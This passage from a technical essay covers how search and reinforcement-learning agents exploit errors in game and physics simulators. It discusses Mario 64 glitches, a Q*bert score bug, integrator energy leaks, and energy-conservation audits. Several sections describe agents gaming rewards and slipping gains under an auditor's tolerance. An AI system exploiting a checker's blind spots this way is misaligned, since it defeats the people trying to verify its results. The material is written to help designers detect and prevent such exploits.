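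We can't tell from either case whether repairs eventually come to an end. Sims's creatures may have kept using smaller errors that nobody noticed, and a third version of the carbon model might have worked. Still, the origin of an error probably explains much of the difference. The bug in Torque was a specific mistake, and correcting it removed the exploit. A finite time step always leaves some error, and each time that error is reduced, an optimizer can search for movements where the remaining error is largest.

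Equations can fail in any case nobody has tested, and that can be almost every case. Sixty carbon atoms have 180 coordinates and 1,770 distances between pairs. Forbidding overlaps excludes only some of the unrealistic arrangements. The physicists could instead have allowed only arrangements similar to those they had tested the model on. That would have blocked many exploits at once, but it might also have excluded the new structure they were looking for.

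A proof that a program matches its specification rules out only coding errors. Even without such errors, an explicit Euler program would have given Sims's swimmers free energy, and the carbon program would have put all the atoms at one point.

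## What have speedrunners and game-testing programs shown?

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. A game on a cartridge never changes, so players can search the same physics for errors for decades. In a tool-assisted speedrun, the player runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The player advances the game one frame at a time, reads its variables from memory, and tries different button presses, returning to a saved state when an attempt goes badly. The finished run is a list of inputs that plays back the same way every time, much like the result of a trajectory optimization.

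Players count each return to a saved state as a re-record. *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (2026) reports 62,095 re-records, more than two for every frame of the run. The run uses a glitch to skip 15 levels in the first minute. A reinforcement-learning agent can make far more attempts, but speedrunners can also study how the game computes motion and look for weaknesses.

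An emulator simulates a console, and the simulation has errors. According to an account on TASVideos, a website for tool-assisted runs, the makers of a 2016 run of Super Mario 64 allowed themselves to exploit errors in the game but not in the emulator. They accepted a slightly slower run so that the same inputs would work on a real Nintendo 64.

### Running backward without a speed limit

In Super Mario 64, released in 1996, the player makes Mario run and jump through three-dimensional levels. When Mario starts a long jump, the game multiplies his speed by 1.5 and caps the result at 48 units per frame. But the game stores backward speed as a negative number, which is never above 48, so the cap doesn't limit it.

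Players exploit this by making Mario long-jump backward in places where he lands almost immediately, such as on stairs or a rising elevator. If he starts at a speed of −16 and loses no speed between jumps, 15 jumps bring him to about −7,000. Each jump multiplies his kinetic energy by 2.25, and nothing in the game supplies that energy. The error is a missing limit on backward speed, and probably an implementation bug, since the designers presumably wanted to keep Mario's speed reasonable in both directions.

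### Through a wall between two checks

The game divides each frame's movement into four quarter-steps and checks for walls only at the end of each one. If Mario would end up less than 50 units from a wall, the game pushes him back to that distance. According to TASVideos, he can pass through the wall if he moves 100 units in one quarter-step, which takes him from 50 units in front of it to 50 units behind it. That requires a speed of 400 units per frame.

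This error is called tunneling. At the forward speed limit of 48, Mario moves only 12 units per quarter-step, so the check works at the speeds the designers expected. It fails when backward jumps make him much faster.

Sometimes the players need to stay just below the threshold. At one point in the 2016 run, Mario has to punch near the corner of a clock without hitting the wall, which would make him lose his speed. The team worked out algebraically that their chosen angle required a speed between 393.7 and 400.1 units per frame, and the improvement saved one frame.

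### Copies of the map

The game stores Mario's position as a floating-point number but converts it to a 16-bit integer before checking for floors and ceilings. A 16-bit integer can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, so larger values wrap around. In an example from *Parallel Universe*, a page on Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game, Mario's position is 40,000, so the game checks for a floor at 40,000 − 65,536, or −25,536. If there is a floor there, Mario can stand at 40,000, far outside the map.

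The floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units, and players call the copies parallel universes. Walls and objects do not repeat, because the game checks for them using Mario's full position.

The game cuts Mario's movement short unless every quarter-step ends over a floor, so to reach a copy he has to move about 65,536 units per quarter-step, or 262,144 per frame. That is more than 5,000 times the forward limit, and at the growth rate above, it takes about 24 backward jumps to reach.

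If he moves 65,600 units in each quarter-step, the floor check treats each one as a move of only 64 units across the original map. After one frame he is four copies away and 256 units farther along. If he then returns in quarter-steps of exactly 65,536 units, he keeps those 256 units and may have bypassed a wall on the way. The error lies in the number format, whose range covered every position the designers expected.

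TASVideos credits a player named Tyler Kehne with identifying parallel universes in 2015, 19 years after the game's release. Kehne and others used them to open a door at the bottom of the castle moat, which lets Mario skip a boss fight. After an earlier breakthrough, one player had written that the only improvement left was to open this door, "which is impossible". Players had shown with modified copies of the game that the door would work underwater if Mario could run there for a single frame.

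The team's solution combined several glitches. Mario first builds up a backward speed of several thousand outside the castle. His vertical movement in a jump grows with his speed, so he can cross the full depth of the moat in one frame and enter a level beneath it. There he jumps backward on an elevator until he is fast enough to reach the parallel universes, then travels through them to the door. The whole game takes less than four and a half minutes.

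The route also has to avoid crashes. While Mario walks, the game multiplies his speed by 16,384 to calculate how far he should lean. At a speed of about 131,000, the result no longer fits in a 32-bit integer, and a Nintendo 64 can crash. According to Ukikipedia, the Wii versions do not crash when a number is too large to convert to an integer, so a route can work on one machine and fail on another.

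Rounding errors can also matter if a player repeats them often enough. According to GamesRadar+, a player named Sjmhrp discovered in 2024 that a rolling log can drift through a cliff because the game stores the log's speed more precisely than its position. The drift has no known use and takes 36 days and 2.8 million repetitions of a 34-frame loop.

### Exploits that programs found in games

Programs have found similar exploits without any information about the code. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each copy and combined the best 50 into the next network. Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

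In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One of the three training runs produced a network that completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million by the time limit, but the game did not advance to the next level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. They say the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. Its cause is still unknown but probably lies in the game's rules rather than its physics.

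The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, although the games differed only in a short random delay at the start. Someone who watched three of those games, chosen at random, would have had nearly a 40% chance of not seeing the exploit.

The same method found another trick in Q*bert, in which the agent jumps off the pyramid so that an enemy follows it and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points to win one back. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the lost life. The trick exploits a bug only if the second account is right. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is hard to settle without the code.

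The NERO robots that wiggled up walls suggest that finding an exploit does not always take a large search. The robots evolved in real time while someone played the game, yet Lehman and colleagues report that the wiggling evolved consistently.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

Game studios have turned this tendency into a testing method. Traditional automated testers follow a navigation mesh, a map of the routes characters are supposed to take, so they rarely go where the designers did not expect them. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) instead rewarded agents for moving toward a goal. The researchers deliberately left one wall without collision detection, and the agents learned to walk through it, while a scripted tester took the long way around. The agents also got stuck in all five traps the researchers had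 planted, and the traps showed up as clusters of places where episodes timed out.

An agent that only wants to reach a goal stops exploring once it has a good route. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded novelty instead. For the *N*th visit to a place, an agent received

*R = 0.5 (1 − N / 500)*

The reward is nearly 0.5 for the first visit, 0.25 for the 250th and zero for the 500th. With 320 agents, the system covered 90% of a 500 m by 500 m map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random reached only the easy areas.

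These agents also found a physics error that nobody had planted. Some got stuck in a gap between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into the sky, probably through the kind of overlap correction that threw the can out of its basket. Gordillo and colleagues noticed because their system recorded any path that left the map. They closed the gap, which fixed the problem at that location but left the engine unchanged.

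In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025), Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues found that several curiosity-driven agents working together covered more of a game than one agent did, and in less time.

A search can have good coverage and still miss ways to exploit a score. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Across twenty separate training runs, the agents found only two ways to score. The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a shot too similar to one an earlier agent had found. In the first experiment with this method, six of the strategies the agents found matched exploits that human testers had discovered.

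These exploits are weaknesses in the goalie's behavior, not in the physics, but the result also matters for physics simulators. When an optimizer keeps returning the same exploit, there may be others that score slightly less and will appear only after someone fixes the first. Fuchs and colleagues also warn that an exploit's failure to reappear after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked, because two runs can find different exploits even in an unchanged game. They recommend that a tester try the old exploit by hand.

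### Testers built on language models

A reinforcement learning agent doesn't flag walking through a wall as an error, so a person has to review what it finds. Language models can do some of this review. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues tested a system called TITAN on two commercial online games. It completed 95% of its tasks and found 15 bugs, four of them previously unknown. The best results from other automated methods were 82% of tasks and nine bugs.

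In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) planted 48 bugs in an unreleased role-playing game. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31. Astra also found 11 that nobody had planted. Another language model, which had access to the game's code, judged the reports and rejected none of Astra's.

Most of these bugs involve quests, misplaced objects or characters getting stuck. The models gave commands such as "talk to this character", and ordinary code handled the movement. An agent limited to such commands could hardly discover the backward long jump, which depends on pressing buttons at the right moments. It might still recognize the jump as a fault if shown it, so a language model could be useful for reviewing what a reinforcement learning agent finds.

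### Why games are an imperfect precedent

Millions of people played Super Mario 64 before anyone identified parallel universes, so even wide use does not show that a simulator is free of exploits. Glitches also become more powerful in combination. The wall check and the 16-bit positions cause little trouble at normal speeds, but a missing speed limit elsewhere in the code makes both exploitable. Someone who tested each part of the game separately, within its expected range, could have missed the problem.

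Combinations also make repairs harder to judge. Shindou, a later edition of Super Mario 64, removed backward long jumps as a source of speed but did not correct the floor check. According to Ukikipedia's list, this edition blocks every known route to parallel universes in six areas, but players can still reach them in seven others by building up speed in different ways.

Games are probably easier to exploit than engineering simulators, though, because their designers want them to be fun and to run fast on cheap hardware. GamesRadar+'s *One of Mario's iconic abilities was actually just a glitch* reports that Nintendo's Shigeru Miyamoto kept a glitch in an early Mario game because "it's fun". Designers of a robot simulator have no reason to multiply a body's speed by 1.5 when it jumps. The best-known glitches also come from popular games with many speedrunners, so they do not show how many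 exploits a typical program contains.

In another respect, games may understate the risk, because a speedrunner can only press buttons, while an evolutionary search can also redesign the body and, in simulators like Cheney's, change the time step.

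## Can an integrator conserve energy and momentum by construction?

An integrator can rule out some time-stepping errors in advance, whereas repairing exploits one at a time may never end. Mathematicians design structure-preserving integrators to keep a property of the true motion, such as momentum or a quantity close to energy, at every step. The simplest example is semi-implicit Euler, the basis of MuJoCo's default integrator.

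### What semi-implicit Euler conserves

Take a 1 kg mass on a spring with angular frequency *w*. Let *q* be its position and *p* its momentum, which for a 1 kg mass has the same value as its velocity. Each step computes

*p′ = p − h w² q*

*q′ = q + h p′*

The energy *E* = ½(*p*² + *w*²*q*²) varies from step to step, but the following quantity stays exactly the same:

*p² + w² q² − h w² p q*

Substituting the new values into the expression confirms this. The last two terms combine into *w*²*q′*(*q′ − hp′*), and by the second formula the bracket equals *q*. That leaves *p′*² + *w*²*qq′*. Replacing *q′* with *q + hp′* gives *p′*(*p′ + hw*²*q*) + *w*²*q*², and by the first formula this bracket equals *p*. Replacing *p′* in *pp′* + *w*²*q*² then gives the original expression.

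Half of this quantity is the modified energy:

*Ẽ = E − (h/2) w² p q*

Since *Ẽ* is constant, *E* can change only when *pq* does, and *pq* rises and falls with each swing. When *hw* is 0.2, *E* stays between *Ẽ*/1.1 and *Ẽ*/0.9 however long the simulation runs. In a plot of *wq* against *p*, the computed points lie on a tilted ellipse instead of the exact solution's circle.

The ellipse gets longer and longer as *hw* approaches 2, and above 2 it becomes a hyperbola. The formula then fails because a hyperbola extends to infinity, so the real energy grows without limit even though the formula still conserves *Ẽ* exactly.

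### From one spring to other systems

Backward error analysis extends this result by constructing slightly different equations that the computed motion solves almost exactly. These equations conserve an energy if the integrator is symplectic, but usually not otherwise.

For a system with one position and one momentum, an integrator is symplectic if each step preserves the area of any patch of starting states on the plot of position against momentum. Explicit Euler multiplies the patch's area by 1 + (*hw*)² at each step. Semi-implicit Euler shears the patch along one axis and then the other, which changes its shape but not its area.

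For systems more complicated than a spring, the modified energy is an endless series in *h* that usually doesn't converge, so mathematicians keep only the first *N* terms. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, prove a bound for a close relative of semi-implicit Euler that splits each velocity update into two halves. After a time *t*, the energy error is at most

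*C h² + C_N h^N t*

for times up to *h*^(−*N*), where *C* and *C_N* do not depend on *h* or *t*. The first term is a wobble that does not grow. The second allows a slow drift, because each step can change the shortened series by about *h*^(*N*+1) and these changes may add up. For sufficiently smooth forces, the best choice of *N* makes the drift exponentially small over exponentially long times. *Backward error analysis for matrix discretizations of 2-D Euler equations* (2026) notes that rounding errors then cause more drift in practice than the method itself.

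This theorem requires motion in a bounded region, smooth forces and a small *hw*, and an agent can break these conditions. Simulations of molecules routinely use an *hw* of about 0.5, where Hairer and colleagues say that backward error analysis no longer applies. For systems with one fixed high frequency, they prove a weaker result that the energy averaged over time stays nearly constant if the step avoids certain resonances. An agent that stiffens a limb raises *hw* toward this less certain range.

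### Momentum from symmetry

Variational integrators start from the action, which is the difference between kinetic and potential energy added up over the whole motion. The true path makes the action stationary, meaning that a tiny change to the path has no first-order effect on it. West (2004), in *Variational Integrators*, approximates the action and derives the integrator from it. For one step from *q* to *q′*, with mass *m* and potential energy *V*, a simple approximation is

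*h [ ½ m ((q′ − q)/h)² − V(q) ]*

Adding this up over all steps and making the sum stationary at each intermediate position gives

*m (q″ − 2q′ + q) / h² = force at q′*

where *q*, *q′* and *q″* are three successive positions. The positions that semi-implicit Euler computes satisfy the same equation.

This derivation also yields a discrete version of Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. Suppose a spring connects two floating masses. Shifting their whole trajectory 1 cm to the right changes neither their velocities nor the length of the spring, so the sum stays the same. Their total momentum is therefore exactly constant at any step size. If rotating the whole system leaves the sum unchanged, angular momentum is constant too. Marsden and West (2001) review many methods with this property in *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators*.

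Most integrators conserve linear momentum, but angular momentum is harder to conserve. In the planetary orbits simulated in the textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, semi-implicit Euler conserved angular momentum exactly, while explicit Euler's error grew with time. Hairer and colleagues point out that Newton used the semi-implicit construction in the *Principia* to prove that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

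A variational integrator would therefore stop an agent from gaining spin in midair through time-stepping errors. It would not help if another part of the simulator broke the symmetry. For example, a contact solver that pushes one limb harder than the other creates momentum with any integrator. This is one possible explanation of the bug that Sims's jumpers found.

### Why no method keeps everything

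In 1988, Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden showed that an integrator with a fixed step cannot in general preserve energy, momentum and symplectic structure all at once. Chin (2021) explains why in *A fundamental derivation of two Boris solvers and the Ge-Marsden theorem*. If a symplectic integrator exactly conserves energy, and energy is the only constant of the motion, the integrator must follow the true path, though perhaps at the wrong speed. Such an integrator would amount to an exact solution, which most systems don't have in any usable form.

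Some researchers have tried to get around this limit by adjusting the time step so that energy stays constant. *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018) explains that these methods must solve coupled nonlinear equations for the positions and the time at every step. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* argues that the limit still applies, because a variable-step method can be rewritten as a fixed-step method by treating time as another coordinate.

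The other choice is to give up symplectic structure. Energy-momentum methods, which Juan Simo and collaborators developed, conserve energy and momentum exactly. Discrete-gradient methods get exact energy conservation by choosing the force to fit the energy. For a 1 kg mass, one such method is

*(q′ − q) / h = (p + p′) / 2*

*(p′ − p) / h = − (V(q′) − V(q)) / (q′ − q)*

The force in the second line is the drop in potential energy divided by the distance moved. Multiplying it by that distance gives exactly the kinetic energy the mass gains, at any step size. But *q′* appears on both sides, so the program usually has to find it by repeated guesses, and it conserves energy only as accurately as it solves the equations.

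### An agent that switches the spring

The energy bound for semi-implicit Euler assumes that the spring's stiffness is constant. An agent that sets the gain of a PD controller can change a joint's stiffness at any time. Suppose it alternates between frequencies *w*₁ and *w*₂. Switching from *w*₁ to *w*₂ at position *q* changes the stored energy by ½(*w*₂² − *w*₁²)*q*². The actuator does this work, so it belongs in *W*, but any other change in energy is unaccounted for.

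At frequency *w*₁, the modified energy is constant, so *E* changes by (*h*/2)*w*₁² times the change in *pq*. Call that change *S*. The agent then switches to *w*₂ until *pq* returns to its starting value, which changes *E* by −(*h*/2)*w*₂²*S*. The energy residual over the cycle is

*R = (h/2) (w₁² − w₂²) S*

*pq* rises while the mass moves through the middle of its swing and falls near the ends. If the spring's stiffness is constant, the effects of the rise and fall cancel. If an agent keeps the spring stiff in the middle and soft at the ends, it gains energy with every swing. The opposite pattern removes energy, so the agent can use the error to brake.

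Suppose the step is 2 ms, *w*₁ is 20 rad/s and *w*₂ is 10 rad/s. The mass crosses the middle with 1 joule of energy. The agent softens the spring when the mass is 5 cm out and moving at 1 m/s, and stiffens it again when the mass returns to 5 cm. Across the middle, *pq* rises from −0.05 to 0.05, so *S* is 0.1 and *R* is 0.03 joules. A real mass would gain no energy, because the two switches happen at the same position and their work cancels.

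The simulated mass's energy increases by 3% in a cycle of about 0.3 seconds. If the agent moves the switching points outward as the swing grows, the energy reaches about 2.7 times its initial value in ten seconds. With a 10 ms time step, the energy gain is about 16% per cycle.

The cause is a timing error of half a step. The simulated mass moves like a real one whose spring switches 1 ms early in both directions, except that a real actuator would have to supply the 0.03 joules. The agent also has to time its switches well. If it always waits for the first step past the 5 cm mark, it switches half a step late on average, and the swing does not grow. The residual is still 0.03 joules, but the energy goes to the actuator, which recovers more than it puts in. This exploit follows from the formula, and no recorded case is known to have used it.

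The Störmer–Verlet method, for which Hairer and colleagues proved their bound, does much better with the same spring. It conserves *p*² + *w*²*q*²(1 − *h*²*w*²/4), so its residual is

*R = (h²/8) (w₁⁴ − w₂⁴) × (change in q²)*

This formula has no *pq* term because the method is the same forward and backward in time. Chin and Scuro (2004), in *Exact evolution of symplectic integrators and their phase errors*, solved a family of symplectic integrators exactly for a spring and found that this symmetry also makes the integrators follow the true motion more closely. The table compares the methods at a 2 ms step, with 1 joule in the stiff phase.

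| Integrator | Energy wobble, stiff spring left unchanged | Largest free gain per switching cycle | Force calculations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-implicit Euler | about 2% | 0.03 J | 1 |
| Störmer–Verlet | about 0.04% | 0.0004 J | 1 |
| Discrete gradient | none | none | usually several |

The discrete-gradient method leaves nothing to exploit here because each step conserves the energy of whichever spring is present. Exact energy conservation may therefore be more useful against an optimizer than symplectic structure, although symplectic methods have stronger theoretical support for long, undisturbed motion.

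### Changing the step

Changing the time step has a similar effect to changing the spring, because the modified energy depends on *h* as well. If semi-implicit Euler takes steps of length *h*₁ in the middle of each swing and *h*₂ near the ends, the residual is

*R = ½ (h₁ − h₂) w² S*

The mass gains 0.04 joules on each half swing with a constant 20 rad/s spring, the same switching points, and steps of 4 ms in the middle of the swing and 2 ms at the ends. Its energy grows about 12-fold in ten seconds, even if the agent does nothing.

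Error control tends to choose steps in this pattern because the estimated error grows with acceleration. A spring's acceleration is greatest at the ends of its swing, so the program shortens its steps there. CENIC chooses its steps this way, but Kurtz and Castro also let it treat controllers implicitly. That would tend to remove energy, so the net effect on a robot is unclear.

*Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics* (2019) notes that symplectic integrators usually lose their advantage when the time step varies, while discrete-gradient methods still conserve energy. Another solution is West's asynchronous integrators, which give each part of a flexible structure, such as a helicopter blade, its own step, so one small, stiff piece does not require short steps for the whole blade.

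### Impacts and friction

An impact breaks the assumption that forces are smooth, and Le Lidec and colleagues note that this makes even advanced time-stepping methods less accurate. A variational method can treat the time of impact as another unknown and make the action stationary with respect to it too, which ensures that an elastic bounce conserves energy. West describes a 2003 method of this type, developed with Fetecau, Marsden and Ortiz, as the first structure-preserving integrator for collisions.

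The program then has to find every impact in order, which Le Lidec and colleagues call intractable for complex robot scenes. Even a single ball that hits the floor at 3 m/s and keeps two-thirds of its speed at each bounce will bounce infinitely many times in 1.2 seconds, so the program needs an extra rule to stop counting impacts.

Asynchronous contact mechanics avoids single impacts by surrounding each body with layers of springs that get stiffer toward the surface. Each layer has its own fixed time step, which is shorter for stiffer layers. Because the stiffness has no upper limit, bodies cannot pass through each other. The many short steps make the method slow, and Kurtz and Castro point out that the method does not guarantee accuracy.

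Rigid IPC, which produced no impossible speeds in Zhou and colleagues' contact tests, gives a geometric guarantee. It adds an energy that rises without limit as the gap *d* between two surfaces shrinks to zero. Below a chosen distance *D*, this energy is proportional to

*− (d − D)² ln(d / D)*

At each step, the program searches for the positions that minimize a total including this energy. Before it accepts any movement, it checks the whole path, including rotation, for collisions and shortens the movement if necessary. Bodies that start apart therefore stay apart, so they can't tunnel through each other or overlap and be violently pushed apart. But each step requires solving a large optimization problem with many collision checks.

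The guarantee does not cover scenes that begin with overlapping objects, so someone would have to repair LIBERO's 650 faulty starting scenes before it could apply to them. It also does not cover energy conservation. Researchers commonly combine the method with implicit Euler, which loses energy, and an agent could still use that loss to slow down without effort.

Friction and motors change a system's energy, so an integrator should not conserve energy when they are present. At most, it can make friction remove energy and account correctly for the motors' work. West expects little benefit from variational methods when such forces dominate, as they do in most walking robots. The methods help more when the forces are weak. In his test on a lightly damped system, a second-order variational method tracked the energy loss better than a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which added damping of its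 own.

### The right energy on the wrong path

A simulation can conserve energy and still put the robot in the wrong place. With a 10 ms step, semi-implicit Euler makes a 20 rad/s spring oscillate 0.17% too fast. After about 94 seconds, the simulated mass is at one end of its swing when the real one is at the other, although its energy error has never exceeded about 11%. In the textbook chapter's orbits, the planet's energy error stays bounded and its angular momentum is exact, but the ellipse slowly rotates and the error in the planet's position keeps growing.

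Long steps make this worse. The discrete-gradient method above conserves the energy of a 250 rad/s spring exactly even at a 20 ms step, but the spring oscillates at only 119 rad/s. An agent could exploit the slower motion while the energy residual stayed at zero, for example by balancing on a stiff leg that would vibrate too fast for a real controller to correct.

Learned simulators have the same limitation. From 2019, researchers built Hamiltonian and Lagrangian neural networks, which learn an energy function or a Lagrangian instead of predicting the next state directly. A Hamiltonian network outputs one number, *H*(*p*, *q*), and the program computes the motion from its slopes:

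*dq/dt = ∂H/∂p*

*dp/dt = − ∂H/∂q*

The exact solution of these equations conserves *H* whatever the network has learned. But the program needs an integrator to solve them, and the integrator's error can end up in the learned energy. Suppose the training data come from a 20 rad/s spring recorded every 10 ms, and the program uses the implicit midpoint rule, which for a spring is the discrete-gradient method. This rule makes springs oscillate too slowly, so the network has to learn a frequency of about 20.07 rad/s to match the data.

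Two papers use backward error analysis to correct for the integrator's error. *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021) uses an altered energy function, chosen so that the integrator's error cancels the alteration. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) trains a network with a simple symplectic integrator, then calculates a more accurate energy from the trained network. *Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics* builds a discrete gradient into the network's equations, so each computed step conserves the learned energy even if the step length varies.

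These corrections remove the integrator's error but not the network's. Suppose lifting a robot onto a step takes 10 joules, but the network, trained on few climbs, has learned a value of 8. The simulated robot then reaches the top with 2 joules more than it should have. Repeating the climb doesn't add more energy, because the learned energy is conserved exactly and coming back down returns only 8 joules. But a policy rewarded for reaching the top needs to exploit the error only once.

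## Can a conservation check catch an exploit?

A well-built integrator limits only its own errors, so a designer may also want to check the resulting motion. A conservation check adds up the energy and momentum in a recorded run and looks for gains with no physical source. The designer doesn't need to know which part of the simulator was at fault, and can run the check on just the winning solutions after the search has ended.

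### What the auditor computes

The auditor computes the energy residual, *R* = Δ*E* − *W* + *D*, for every step. This requires a log of the masses, the positions and velocities before and after the step, and every force that motors, dampers, fluids and contacts applied. Zhou and colleagues log most of this for robot benchmarks, including any changes a benchmark's own code makes between steps. RoboCasa's code, for example, sets a door's joint directly, which can add energy without any force. But SimuGuard merges all contacts between the same two bodies, so an audit of angular momentum would also need the separate contact points.

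The auditor has to compute *W* from the distance the program actually moved the body. If the auditor instead estimates that distance from the average of the old and new velocities, *W* will exactly equal the change in kinetic energy for any force and any time step. The spurious energy that Sims's swimmers gained by twitching would then count as work by their muscles, and *R* would be zero.

For impacts, the auditor should use the average of the velocities before and after, because the velocity changes abruptly within the step. If a 1 kg ball hits the floor at 3 m/s and wrongly leaves at 3.5 m/s, the impulse is 6.5 newton-seconds and the average velocity is 0.25 m/s upward, so the contact added their product, about 1.6 joules. A fixed floor should never add energy over a whole contact, although a soft contact may store energy and return it a few steps later. The auditor should count as *D*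 only the energy that contacts and dampers can be shown to have removed, because setting *D* to whatever energy went missing would make every account balance.

The energy removed by friction must be counted separately, because it can hide a gain elsewhere. When the altered contact law makes a skidding 1 kg box hop, the upward force adds 0.08 joules while friction removes 0.18. The net loss of 0.10 joules looks ordinary, and the error shows only when the upward force's contribution is checked on its own. Friction should also never push a surface in the direction it is sliding relative to the other surface.

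The auditor also compares changes in total momentum with the impulses from outside the body. In free flight without air, the center of mass must keep its horizontal velocity and gain 9.81 m/s of downward velocity every second, whatever the limbs do. Angular momentum about the center of mass must stay constant. This check could have shown whether the PyBullet robots that learned to fly only jumped too hard or whether something kept pushing them up.

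All these numbers have to come from the same instant. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that Reacher, a standard robot-arm benchmark, reports the arm's angles from the end of a step but the fingertip's position from partway through it. That mismatch is harmless, about six parts in a billion. But for a 1 kg ball falling at 3 m/s, a log that combined its new speed with its height from one 2 ms step earlier would make the calculated energy wrong by about 59 millijoules (mJ).

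### Which check catches which error

The table applies these checks to errors from earlier sections. The entries follow from the mechanics, since few of these cases have published logs.

| Error | Energy residual | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching under explicit Euler | Positive | Energy residual |
| Overlap removed in one step | Positive | Energy residual |
| Free braking under implicit Euler | Negative | Energy residual, if losses count too |
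| Collision that pushes one limb harder than the other | Usually positive | Total momentum |
| Box surfing | Zero | Momentum, if every push needs an opposite push |
| Ball that passes through a wall | Zero | The ball's path compared with the wall |
| Box that hovers as it slides | Zero | The gap at every contact that pushes |
| Object stuck to an open gripper | Usually zero | Contacts that pull |
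| Body moved too far by rounding | Zero | Distance moved compared with velocity |
| Full torque at any speed | Zero | The motor's measured limits |

Conservation checks are therefore best at catching integrator errors and overlaps between bodies, and they miss physical requirements that the simulator leaves out. Box surfing also passes the momentum check if the auditor treats the agents' self-propulsion as an outside force, as the simulator does.

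The audit program can contain errors too. If it rejects a run when the residual is above a limit, a run whose energy becomes NaN will pass, as Feldt's aircraft brakes probably did. The program should instead accept a run only if the residual is within the limit.

### How large an error is normal

A correct simulator also has a residual, so the auditor needs a tolerance. Under semi-implicit Euler, a body of mass *m* in free fall loses

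*½ m g² h²*

of energy at every step. With a 1 ms step this is 0.048 mJ for a 1 kg ball and 0.96 mJ for a 20 kg robot. An audit that allowed the robot less than 1 mJ of error per step in either direction would therefore reject almost any ordinary jump.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael set their tolerance by measuring a trusted simulator's errors. They record that simulator and the one under test, split both recordings into blocks, and flag a physical rule if its errors are consistently larger in the simulator under test. In noise-free recordings, the method found all 15 faults they had planted, identified the rule each one broke, and raised no alarm on two healthy systems. With slight noise, a version that compared whole runs found 12.

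The accuracy of the trusted simulator limits how tight a tolerance measured this way can be. At Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2 s, the integrator's own energy drift hid even a 30% error in a link's mass. At 0.05 s, the method detected errors of 0.1%. The method also needs quantities that stay constant, and it found none in two walking benchmarks, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Auditing walking robots therefore requires logging contact and motor forces, which are needed to compute the residual.

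*PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that simulates 3D scenes, uses fixed percentages instead. Total momentum may change by up to 5% in a collision, and the acceleration of a falling object must be within 5% of gravity. These limits are reasonable for judging one collision, but an agent that gained 5% at every collision would double its momentum after about 14 collisions. An elastic collision must also keep at least 95% of its kinetic energy, but the check as written has no upper limit, so a collision that created energy would pass. For two colliding spheres, a separate comparison with the exact solution would catch the gain.

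### Spending the tolerance

When a conservation check is part of the score, an agent can still exploit errors smaller than the check's tolerance. Suppose a simulator takes 1,000 steps a second and the designer rejects any run whose energy residual exceeds 1 mJ in a single step. An agent that gains just under 1 mJ of spurious energy at every step accumulates almost 10 joules in ten seconds, enough to lift a 1 kg object about a meter. Under explicit Euler, a muscle that jerks a 0.1 kg flipper back and forth with 14 newtons gains 0.98 mJ per step. A search could reach that force gradually, because each slightly stronger jerk makes the swimmer faster until the check rejects the run.

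Keeping the check out of the search weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it. If a designer discards a winner that fails the audit and reruns the search until one passes, they are also selecting for exploits that fit within the tolerance.

Setting a stricter limit on energy gains than on losses can help. The robot's normal error in flight is a loss, so the designer could allow a loss of 1 mJ per step but a gain of only 0.05 mJ, which cuts the allowed gain over ten seconds to 0.5 joules. But springs and stiff joints normally have errors in both directions. Under semi-implicit Euler, a spring with energy *E* can gain up to about (*hw*)²*E* in one step and lose it again later in the swing. With *w* = 20 rad/s and a step *h* of 1 ms, that is 0.4 mJ for each joule in the spring, so the 0.05 mJ limit would reject an ordinary spring.

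A limit on single steps also misses the agent that stiffens a spring in the middle of each swing and softens it at the ends. With a 2 ms step, that agent gains 0.03 joules per cycle, but none of its steps has a larger residual than the same stiff spring would have if left alone. Adding up the residuals catches the agent, because the total for an undisturbed spring with 1 joule stays within a range of about 0.04 joules. The switching agent's total passes 0.05 joules in its second cycle.

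### Running totals and passivity observers

Robotics engineers have used such totals for more than two decades. A haptic device is a motorized handle that lets a person feel virtual objects, and it can start to shake if the program returns more energy than the hand put in. Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002), in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, describe a passivity observer that measures this energy while the device runs. It computes

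*E* observed = *h* × (sum of force × velocity over all steps so far)

where the product is positive when energy flows into the system. A negative total means that the system has generated energy. A second component, the passivity controller, then adds just enough damping to remove it. According to *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), engineers widely use this approach in haptics and networked robotics, at some cost in performance.

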